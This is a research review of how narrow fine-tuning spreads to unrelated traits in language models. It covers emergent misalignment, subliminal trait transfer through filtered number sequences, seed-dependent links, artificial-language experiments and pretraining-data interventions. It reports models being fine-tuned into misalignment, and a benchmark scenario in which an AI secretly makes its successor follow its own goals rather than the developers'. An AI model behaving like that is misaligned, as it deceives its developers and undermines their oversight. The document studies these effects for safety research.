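Independent data do not guarantee a separated code either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independent factors cannot determine which code a model learns unless assumptions are built into the model or the data. In the independent arm, for example, half the speakers are honest, half are kind, and half are either both or neither. Whether a speaker's honesty and kindness match is therefore independent of whether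 the speaker is honest, so a network could in principle encode "honest" and "matching" instead of "honest" and "kind". Fine-tuning that changed "honest" but not "matching" would then reverse kindness in every answer. The average rate of kindness would stay at 50%, so the team would have to look at how kindness and dishonesty go together in single answers. A language model has little reason to learn such a code, because its text describes people as kind but never as matching.

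### Whether large networks mix unrelated concepts

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that real networks rarely pack unrelated concepts together, which is called superposition. Cammarata and another researcher found the circuit that introduced superposition to much of the field. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons (single units of the network) in the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network uses that combination.

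Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret after modern changes to the architecture, up from almost none with the same data and model size. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of one concept. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

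The essay's claim about small networks matters most for spillover. Cammarata reports that when a network has less room, its neurons come to cover broader concepts, so one neuron might respond to cars of every kind. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises a related test in which Cammarata cut layers down to very few neurons, and those neurons still did not take on unrelated concepts. If traits behave the same way, a small network might merge lying and cheating into general dishonesty, but it should not tie honesty to an unrelated trait. Whether honesty and kindness count as related may depend on the training text.

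A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports part of this. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role or one dominant role, although they accept that some combine unrelated roles.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites two critics who are not persuaded by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the companion paper's error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family,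 the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This increase makes large models look harder to study, but it does not show whether individual neurons mix unrelated concepts.

Traits could interfere even if every neuron represented only one feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, and neurons with mixed meanings are only one possible symptom. In a typical language model, each layer has several times as many neurons as there are dimensions in the channel that carries results between layers, so the directions in which the neurons write to that channel cannot all be at right angles. Researchers also usually find traits as directions across many activations, so checking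 individual neurons could miss an overlap between honesty and kindness.

### Why a general change is easier than a narrow one

A network could also link traits because a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues found no training schedule that kept bad behaviour narrow, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) kept it narrow by changing the training objective in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and added a penalty for answering differently from the original model on other subjects. This produced a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

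The researchers then compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning finds. The general solution had lower loss (the error on the training examples) and needed a smaller change to the model to reach a given loss. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to the learned change damaged it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment.

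Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, tends to find small changes, and this tendency belongs to the learner. Which changes are small depends on what the model has already learned. A simplified linear model separates the two. Let u be the change to a general "bad advice" direction and v the change to a "bad medical advice" direction, and let a and c be the strength with which the network already responds to each. Training on medical examples requires

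a·u + c·v = 1

and gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest u² + v². The amount of bad advice on other subjects is then

a·u = a² / (a² + c²)

If a = 3 and c = 1, bad advice is 90% as strong outside medicine as within it, compared with 10% if a = 1 and c = 3. The training rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a and c, which pretraining has largely set.

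Soligo and colleagues also found that moving a model along the general direction changed its predictions on pretraining-style text more than moving it along the narrow one. This suggests that the pretraining text helped make the general direction strong, because pretraining would tend to develop directions that matter for predicting ordinary writing. But all their models had learned from ordinary text, so the architecture might have favoured a general direction whatever the text contained.

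Repeating the comparison on the independent arm would help. General dishonesty should still be easier to learn there than dishonesty about medicine, because the speakers in that corpus behave consistently across subjects. Comparing a model that becomes only dishonest with one that becomes both dishonest and unkind would be more informative. If the combined change were still smaller or more stable than becoming dishonest alone, the text's correlations could not be the reason.

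These measurements may also depend on details of the fine-tuning data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few good examples. Most of the effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so a claim that one solution is stable also needs to control for answer length.

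### Traits passed on through meaningless data

Subliminal learning gives stronger evidence that a model's weights can link unrelated behaviours. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. According to Anthropic's summary, misalignment also passes from teacher to student this way, and computer code and mathematical reasoning can carry traits too.

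The transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, or from models that behave almost alike. If the numbers carried a hidden meaning that any model could learn, other models should have learned it too. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filter missed some meaningful references, according to Scientific American. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they go with.

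A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ, and that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input x, let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs, at learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is

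Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is about. If the student starts from different weights, its table J also differs, and the guarantee no longer holds. The result covers one small step and does not establish how much of the trait the student acquires.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network with no pretraining. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match those extra outputs, on images of random noise, and could then classify more than half of a set of real digits. This worked only when the student started from the same random weights as the teacher. No text or image had paired the extra outputs with the digits, so the link could not have come from the data.

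Superposition may be part of the explanation in language models. *It's Owl in the Numbers* reports that raising the probability of the word "owl" also raises that of seemingly unrelated tokens such as "087". A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more using only a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap, as the features do in the pentagon. In one test, telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%.

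Even so, these experiments don't show that honesty and kindness affect each other. The student learns from a teacher that already has the trait, and every sequence contains a faint trace of it. The decorrelated experiment needs answers without such traces, and those answers are hard to get from a language model. For instance, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that traits passed from a teacher model despite filtering.

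### How the training method changes the result

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how far subliminal learning depends on the adapter. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from teachers that loved a particular animal and counted how often the student named it. The table gives their percentages by rank.

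| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 21.4 | 2.1 |

Both preferences rose and then fell as the rank grew, although their peaks differed, and the transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning. The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a dialogue. Students named owls 21.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 1.0% of the time with an empty one. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the adapter and the context.

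*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply, disputes Nief and colleagues' finding about rank. They had used one learning rate throughout, but adapters of lower rank need a higher one. With the best learning rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared. Low ranks now picked up the trait from 10,000 examples, while the highest ranks and full fine-tuning needed more. With 250,000 examples, every rank acquired it. Full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of examples grew towards a million. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

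So the rank affects how much data the transfer takes, and using a single learning rate can make this effect look like a limit on what the network can learn. A low rank is not always an advantage, either. When the students learned from pairs of better and worse answers, with a different model and trait, transfer rose with the rank. The researchers can't fully explain the reversal.

A team measuring residual spillover could make the same mistake if it compared adapters with full fine-tuning at only one learning rate and one amount of data. It might attribute to the adapter a link that full fine-tuning would also produce with more examples. Sampled answers can also hide a gradual change. In one full fine-tuning run from the reply, the model almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily. The team should therefore record the probabilities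 of kind and unkind answers as well as count the answers.

Changing the optimiser made less difference. Nief and colleagues got similar transfer from AdamW, Muon and plain stochastic gradient descent. This is some evidence that the optimiser matters little in fine-tuning, but they did not vary it in pretraining.

### Links that change with the seed

The most direct evidence that chance can create links comes from a preliminary study without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on lists of random numbers from 0 to 999. They estimated whether training on each number in the lists would push the model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but switched off the training signal from some of the numbers.

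Ignoring the 27% of numbers that most disfavoured elephants raised the share of "elephant" answers from 17% to 80%. The same procedure for cats raised their share from 2% to 54%. Ignoring the numbers that favoured elephants cut the elephant share almost to zero, while ignoring numbers at random left it near its starting level. The lists came from a random number generator, so they contained no signal from a teacher. Long and Paulo are unsure why the selection works. When they scored the numbers with the released model instead of the copy trained on the random lists, ignoring the anti-elephant numbers raised the elephant share only to about 25–28%, so the links between numbers and animals may arise partly during fine-tuning.

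Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with different seeds and data orders. Such models learn from the same text, so any given number and animal occur together equally often in their training data. Correlations in the text therefore cannot explain why 64 counts against elephants in one such model and not in another.

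The same reasoning applies to traits. Let L(D, s) be the spillover from honesty to kindness in a model pretrained on data D with seed s, and split it into two parts:

L(D, s) = M(D) + δ(D, s)

M is the average over many seeds, and δ is each seed's departure from it. If δ changes while D stays fixed, the data alone cannot have produced δ. Even if δ were always zero, M could still come from the architecture or the optimiser, which are the same for every seed. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a contribution from the learner but cannot rule one out.

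Other experiments show that chance also affects broader behaviour. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* describes a small agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Across 100 retrainings that differed only in their random seed, some agents were outliers in how they behaved outside their training. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a language model experiment in which copies of Qwen3.5-2B rewarded their own answers. The 60 runs used the same prompts in the same order, yet the personas ranged from a Party loyalist to one that claimed human-like feelings. These personas are closer to the traits at issue here, but each copy learned from its own answers, so a small early difference could grow, and the runs did not really share one dataset.

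The seed probably matters less for honesty and kindness than for numbers and animals. Ordinary text contains a great deal of evidence about whether honest people are kind, but almost none about whether 64 goes with elephants, so a network can link 64 and elephants either way without making worse predictions. Hunter and colleagues found similar spillover in different models, which suggests that the text, or something else the models share, largely determines the links between traits like honesty and kindness.

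We can't assume the same agreement in the independent arm, where the text no longer favours a link in either direction. But that corpus contains as many kind liars as unkind ones, so a network that linked lying with unkindness would predict their words less well. Pretraining should therefore weaken an accidental link between honesty and kindness, whereas nothing in ordinary text would weaken one between the number 64 and elephants. Experiments would have to show how much of the link survives. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* uses the PolyPythias, small language models trained with several different seeds, which are convenient for such experiments.

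Any such comparison has to separate the effect of the pretraining seed from other sources of chance. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in their results came from the seed used to generate the number sequences, and little from the seed used in fine-tuning. A team that generated new fine-tuning answers for every model could therefore mistake differences between the answers for differences between the networks. Even if every model is trained on the same answers, some noise will remain. Suppose the spillover has a standard deviation of 5 points across models with different pretraining seeds, and of 4 points when the team fine-tunes and tests one pretrained model repeatedly. If the effect of the pretraining seed is independent of this remaining noise, their variances add, so the pretraining seed accounts for a variance of 25 − 16 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points.

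## Models trained from scratch on artificial worlds

Researchers can choose which traits occur together in a language they invent, but not in human writing. A small network can learn such a language, and training one from random weights takes little compute and ensures that no human text affects the result. Askin and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment. Their experiment also comes close to measuring residual spillover, although they did not design it for that purpose and one stage of their training may have created the links they observed.

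### An invented language with two answers to every question

The basic unit of the language is a step, which stands for one idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. World 1, the smaller of two artificial worlds, has 48 steps. Each step has its own grammar, a set of rules that generates many short strings of tokens. Whenever a step occurs, the generator samples a new string from the step's grammar, much as people phrase one idea in different ways. The network receives only the tokens and has to infer the steps from them.

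A domain corresponds to a subject, such as medicine. It contains 16 of the steps and a set of arrows that determine which step can follow which. The generator writes a prompt by taking a random walk of three to six steps along the arrows. World 1 has five domains. One is the original, three are altered copies that share 13, 10 and 7 of its steps, and one is unrelated to it.

Each task has two variants, which are rules for choosing which steps of the walk make up the answer. In the first-or-last task, the answer is the last step under variant 1 and the first step under variant 2. Neither variant is more correct, but the researchers call variant 1 aligned and variant 2 misaligned so that a switch to variant 2 can stand in for misbehaviour. World 1 has six tasks, which makes 30 combinations of a domain and a task, called cells.

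Suppose a first-or-last prompt follows a walk through steps 4, 25 and 46. With invented token numbers, the prompt might be 311 87 (the task label), 12 440 9 (step 4), 205 33 (step 25) and 78 501 6 (step 46). Under variant 1, the answer is a new string for step 46, such as 501 78, followed by a closing string for the task. Under variant 2, the answer is a new string for step 4, such as 9 440, followed by the same closing string. Copying tokens from the prompt usually fails, so the network has to identify the step and produce another of its strings.

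The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design, in three stages. They first pretrained it on about 246 million tokens covering every cell. In World 1, 60% of the pretraining examples used variant 2. They then aligned the network with 3,000 updates on variant 1 in every cell. Finally, they fine-tuned it on variant 2 in a single cell, with only 10 updates of 16 examples each.

They measured how much the share of variant-2 answers rose from the aligned network to the fine-tuned one. Each cell had about 100 to 130 test prompts, so its figure has a standard error of around 5 percentage points.

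### How far the change spread

In the main World 1 experiment, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the unique-or-repeated task in the original domain. Before fine-tuning, the network gave variant 1 at least 88% of the time in every cell. The table shows how much more often it gave variant 2 on each task after fine-tuning, as a range across the five domains.

| Task | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Rise in variant 2 (points) |
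|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| First or last | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Second or second-to-last | Second and last steps | Second-to-last and first steps | 11 to 21 |
| Ends or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11 to 21 |
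| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk | First step that does not | About 0 |

On the trained task, the change was about as large in the unrelated domain as in the original one. This is one behaviour spreading to new subjects, whereas the rises on the other tasks correspond to spillover between traits, because the fine-tuning data contained no examples of them. Nearly all the answers still matched one of the two variants, so the network had switched rules rather than broken down.

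The same researchers found a similar pattern in three ordinary chat models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers to requests for advice, tutoring, critique or summaries about medicine, finance or sport. Misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across kinds of request.

World 2 has 64 steps, ten domains and twelve tasks, and its pretraining text used the two variants equally often. After eight updates on variant 2 of the first-or-last task in one domain, variant 2 rose by an average of 37 points on that task. It also rose by 41 points on most-or-least-frequent and 34 on ends-or-middle, but by only about 0 to 5 on five other tasks. Variant 2 still rose by 21 to 37 points on the first-or-last task in two domains that the researchers had kept out of all three training stages.

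The researchers made a finer comparison using four more tasks in World 2, each of which divides the 64 steps into two halves. Variant 1 is the first step of the walk that belongs to one half, and variant 2 is the first that belongs to the other. The researchers fine-tuned the network on one of these tasks. The halves in the other three shared 28, 24 and 16 of their 32 steps with the halves in the trained task. Two halves chosen at random would share 16 on average, so the last task's rule was unrelated to the trained one. Spillover fell as the overlap shrank, and it fell more steeply than when the domains became less alike.

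### Why similar rules are only part of the explanation

Askin and colleagues suggest that variant 2 spread most to tasks that select steps similarly, by position or count. The rules they give for the tasks fit this explanation less well than the task names imply, because each rule needs a fallback for walks where its main condition fails.

In World 1, a walk can't visit the same step twice in a row. Averaged over the possible maps of arrows, each new step is equally likely to be any of the other 15 until one repeats. A three-step walk has no repeats with probability 14/15, and a six-step walk with probability 14/15 × 13/15 × 12/15 × 11/15 = 0.47. Across the four lengths, about 70% of walks have no repeats. In those walks, the unique-or-repeated task has no repeated step to select, so variant 1 selects the first step and variant 2 falls back to the last, which is the reverse of the first-or-last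 task.

So in most examples, the fine-tuning taught the network to give the last step instead of the first. If the network had simply learned to favour last steps, its answers on the first-or-last task would have stayed on variant 1. Instead, they moved 28 to 39 points towards first steps.

The results on the majority task are even harder to explain. Only about 2% of walks have a step that makes up more than half of the walk. In the other 98%, variant 1 is the last step and variant 2 is the first, exactly as in first-or-last. Yet results on the majority task hardly changed in World 1, or even in World 2, where the researchers had fine-tuned the network on first-or-last.

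The most-or-least-frequent task fits the researchers' explanation better. When no step repeats, all steps are equally frequent, and the code breaks the tie using an order that probably follows the walk. If so, this task would usually have the same two answers as the unique-or-repeated task, which would explain its large rise in World 1.

If the code follows the published rules, similar computation can't explain the whole pattern. Giving the first step in one task and giving the last step in another are alike in that the alignment stage had trained the network away from both.

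### Whether this is residual spillover

The answer depends on how the pretraining text assigned the variants. Askin and colleagues write that each example targets variant 1 or variant 2 in fixed proportions, and they don't mention any author who would use the same variant on several tasks. If the generator drew the variant separately for each example, the variants on any two tasks would be independent, so correlations in the pretraining text couldn't explain why training on one task changed others. The spillover would have to come from the learner or the later training, and the experiment would approximate the independent arm of the decorrelated design.

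The researchers do not make this argument. A search in December 2026 found no public copy of their code, which would show whether the draws were independent.

Unlike speakers in the independent arm, nobody in the artificial worlds has stable habits, because the variant can change between two examples of the same task. The corpus therefore gave the network no evidence that variants belong to speakers, and the experiment can't show how the network would treat a speaker whose traits were stable but independent.

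The absence of speakers makes one result more informative. Askin and colleagues compared the activations of the aligned and fine-tuned World 1 networks on 500 prompts and extracted the main direction in which they differed. Adding this direction to the aligned network at five times its natural strength cut variant-1 answers from 96% to 23% across all 30 cells, and variant-2 answers replaced most of them. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned network had a smaller effect, reducing variant-2 answers from 42% to 32%. In World 2, where the researchers tested only the first-or-last task, adding the direction raised variant-2 answers from 22% to 44%, and subtracting it lowered them from 58% to 49%.

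Wang and colleagues had found a comparable feature in GPT-4o that responded to villains in the pretraining text. The artificial worlds contain no villains or other characters, yet one direction still controlled behaviour across many tasks. A network can therefore acquire such a direction without learning personas, so finding one in a chat model is weak evidence that personas caused it.

### Independent parts can stay separate

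The best evidence from an artificial language suggests that networks keep independent behaviours separate in pretraining, which counts against the idea that they tend to join them whatever their data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small networks on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. At each moment the processes' outputs combined into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the token showed that it had five parts.

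To predict well, a network has to track how likely each process is to be in each of its states. This takes two numbers per process, because each process has three dimensions of state and the probabilities must add up to 1. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

The trained networks used about 11 dimensions and represented the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. So did networks with enough room for the combined record, and a network trained on processes that influenced one another, as long as the tokens already accounted for those influences. Correlated data therefore need not produce a merged representation. A network could store honesty and kindness separately and still use one to predict the other.

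Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones. A random token is uninformative about all five processes at once, and the network can't identify which tokens are random. This links the processes, so keeping a separate record of each one loses information. The networks still learned the separate representation within a few hundred updates, and expanded it only later when the noise was strong.

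This preference for separate parts comes from the learner and works against learner-driven entanglement. Shai and colleagues never fine-tuned the networks on one process and tested them on the others, so the result is not direct evidence about spillover. But if pretraining on independent parts tends to keep them separate, the links in Askin and colleagues' networks more likely arose at a later stage.

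### What the alignment stage may have added

The most obvious possible cause is the alignment stage, which trained variant 1 on all tasks at once. After pretraining, the network could give either variant's answer to any task, so alignment had to make it prefer variant 1 on every task. Learning a single switch for all tasks may be easier than learning a separate one for each. Fine-tuning on one task could then turn the shared switch back for all tasks.

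Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic and found some evidence that they compute both a true and a false answer, then select one. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's activations) recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%, but did far worse on answers to unrelated operations. These results held for both truthful and untruthful agents. If the networks do work this way, fine-tuning would only have to change which answer they select.

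*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) offers related evidence from another artificial language. Safety training grouped safe and unsafe prompts into separate clusters and made the network less sensitive to the unsafe ones. The study supports earlier findings that safety training changes a model very little, which would make the training easy to undo.

But undoing the alignment can't explain all the changes in World 1. A full return to the pretraining mixture would bring variant 2 to 60% on every task, a rise of at most 60 points. On the most-or-least-frequent task it rose by up to 78 points, so something else must have caused part of that rise. The majority task did not change, which also shows that fine-tuning did not cancel the alignment evenly. The smaller rises on the other three tasks could still be a partial return to what the network did before alignment.

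Two changes to the training would test this. The first is to skip the alignment stage and fine-tune the pretrained network directly, starting from a mixture of the two variants. If the other tasks no longer moved, alignment had created the link. The second is to align half the tasks to variant 1 and half to variant 2, then fine-tune one task away from its aligned variant. If the network had learned a common switch for following its alignment, every task should move away from its own aligned variant, so those aligned to variant 2 would move towards variant 1. Neither change requires pretraining again.

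### Changing how common a variant is

Askin and colleagues also tested whether the pretraining text affects how far variant 2 spreads. They pretrained four networks on World 2, with variant 2 making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples, and aligned them all in the usual way. In separate runs, they then fine-tuned each network on variant 2 of the easiest task, first-or-last, and on variant 2 of the hardest, where the answer lists all the steps of the walk that belong to one half of the pool.

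With the easy task, the average variant-2 rate in the other cells stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining mixture. With the hard task, it rose from about 7% to about 15% as the share of variant 2 in pretraining grew from 32.5% to 100%. Stronger learning in the fine-tuned cell does not explain this rise, because the rate in the other cells also grew as a share of the rate in the fine-tuned cell, from 20% to 37%.

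The researchers call this average "cross-domain", but it covers all 95 cells outside the fine-tuned one, and 88 of those involve a different task, so it largely measures spillover between tasks. They also did not subtract the rate before fine-tuning. Networks that saw more of variant 2 in pretraining might have used it more often even after alignment, which would look like greater spread.

The easy task partly tests whether the starting rate explains the hard task's rise. Its runs started from the same four aligned networks and averaged over almost the same cells, so a higher starting rate should have raised its figures too, but they stayed flat. The starting rate could explain the whole rise only if the easy task's real spillover had shrunk by about the same amount, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Chance differences between the networks are harder to rule out, since each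 mixture had only one network.

The paper's claim narrowed between versions. The conference abstract, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, states in general terms that the composition of pretraining data shapes later misalignment. The revised version limits the effect to a hard task, which fits the numbers better.

Even if the effect is real, it is not data inheritance as defined here, because the sweep changes how common variant 2 is, not how it correlates across tasks. If the draws are independent, the correlation is zero in the three mixed corpora. In the corpus that contains only variant 2, nothing varies, so there is no correlation to measure. Askin and colleagues suggest that for hard tasks, the network needs variant 2 in its pretraining data to build the representations that let the variant spread. This is another reason to keep each trait's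 frequency the same in every arm of the decorrelated design.

### Artificial worlds that do have authors

Other researchers have built artificial corpora in which behaviours depend on the author, but have not combined these corpora with narrow fine-tuning. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 invented encyclopedia articles. One third of the authors believed one set of statements, A, one third believed another, B, and the rest believed everything in both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. The articles did not name their authors.

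A linear probe on the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to infer a hidden author solely from which statements occurred together, and its representation of that author controlled what it wrote. The persona account of spillover requires both abilities.

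Joshi and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by changing how behaviours were grouped. In one corpus, no agent was truthful in general. In a second, two agents were truthful about all four arithmetic operators and a third was untruthful about all four. Networks trained on the second corpus predicted true answers on an unseen operator for a new agent with a truthful record, and false answers for one with an untruthful record. These predictions varied little over ten repetitions.

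If we treat truthfulness about each operator as a separate trait, this changed the correlation between traits. It also changed how common truthfulness was, since eight of the 12 combinations of agent and operator were mostly truthful in the corpus with consistent agents, compared with six in the other. A token identified the agent in every equation, so the networks did not have to infer who was speaking, whereas a model of ordinary text does.

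The same study also fine-tuned Alpaca, a chat model whose pretraining the researchers did not control. Training on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions raised Alpaca's truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data did not raise truthfulness. The researchers did not fine-tune the arithmetic networks, whose corpus they controlled, so the study never combined fine-tuning with a controlled corpus.

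### The missing arm

The artificial language of Askin and colleagues could combine these halves if its examples had authors. During pretraining, the network reads examples in windows of 256 tokens. Judging by the grammars' string lengths, each example takes 25 to 30 tokens, so a window holds about nine. The generator could assign each window a hidden author whose habits determine the variants. The network would then benefit from inferring the author from the early examples, as it did in the encyclopedia experiment.

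For a correlated arm, half the authors would prefer variant 1 and half variant 2. Suppose each author follows this preference on a given task with probability q, chosen separately for each task and then kept throughout the window. The correlation between the variants on any two tasks is then

(2q − 1)²

With q = 0.89, this is about 0.6, the value in the correlated arm of the full design. In an independent arm, each author would still use only one variant per task but choose it by a separate coin toss for each task. In a reversed arm, authors who used variant 1 on one group of tasks would tend to use variant 2 on the others. Variant 2 would make up half the examples in all three arms.

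The independent arm would be like the existing World 2 corpus, but with stable authors. Comparing the two would show whether stability alone changes the spillover. As in the full design, the reversed arm would be the strongest test, because links that come from similar computation or from the alignment stage should not reverse there. The corpora are small enough to repeat each arm with many random seeds.

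Even a clear result on the artificial tasks would not show how closely traits such as honesty and kindness are related inside a network. The two variants have no moral meaning, and a network distinguishes them by the positions, counts or identities of steps. Honesty and kindness could be as closely related as two ways of picking a step, or as unrelated as two arbitrary halves of a pool.

A corpus of simple stories would be closer to human language. *LECAT* (2026) describes a GPT-2 model with 68 million weights, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories. The researchers inserted text about invented groups, including "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. The inserted text links a group to a feature rather than one trait to another, but the same method could add characters whose honesty and kindness are correlated in one corpus and independent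 in another.

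## Language models pretrained on filtered, supplemented or historical text

Researchers who pretrain models on real text can't assign traits to its writers, so they have made simpler changes, such as deleting some documents, adding synthetic ones, or replacing modern writing with old books and newspapers. Unlike the networks in the artificial worlds, these models learn from human language. But most of these changes affect how common a trait is, while a test of data inheritance has to change which traits occur together.

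### What a filter can leave in place

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 speakers, of whom 200 are dishonest, and 160 of those are also unkind. The table shows how two filters would change this invented corpus. Filter A deletes three quarters of the dishonest speakers, at the same rate for kind and unkind ones. Filter B deletes 150 of the 160 who are also unkind.

| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
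| Honest, kind | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Honest, unkind | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Dishonest, kind | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Dishonest, unkind | 160 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all speakers who are dishonest | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of all speakers who are unkind | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Share of dishonest speakers who are unkind | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Each filter deletes 150 speakers and leaves 50 dishonest ones, so dishonesty is equally rare after either. But after filter A, four in five dishonest speakers are still unkind. Data inheritance therefore predicts that a model made completely dishonest by narrow fine-tuning will be unkind in 80% of its answers, the same rate as without filtering. If the model starts at the corpus's rate of unkindness, the predicted rise is 56 points after filter A, compared with 48 without filtering, because filter A lowers the starting rate. After filter B, honest and dishonest speakers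 are unkind equally often, so data inheritance predicts no rise.

The correlation coefficient is misleading here. Filter A lowers it from 0.51 to 0.33, but only because the filter makes dishonest speakers rarer. A dishonest speaker is still as likely to be unkind as before.

Adding good speakers has the same limitation. If a team adds 150 honest, kind speakers to the original corpus, 80% of the dishonest speakers are still unkind.

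A filter that deleted every dishonest speaker would remove any correlation between honesty and other traits, because honesty would no longer vary. But the model would also have no evidence about what dishonest people are like, so any spillover into other traits after training on lies would depend on the learner.

Real filters probably fall between A and B, because their builders select documents by keyword or harm score without counting which traits occur together in the remaining speakers.

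### Removing and adding text about AI

Stories about AI are a plausible cause of emergent misalignment, since a model that learns to behave badly might be imitating the evil computers of science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on corpora that differed only in their content about AI.

The researchers trained one model on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they deleted documents that discussed AI or described robots and other intelligent non-human beings in negative terms, about 9% of the corpus, then repeated some of the remaining text to restore the length. They trained the last two models on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly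 in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each gave an AI a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles, and held out the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

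| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added examples of good behaviour helped just as much on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The added examples of bad behaviour did not have this wider effect. Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

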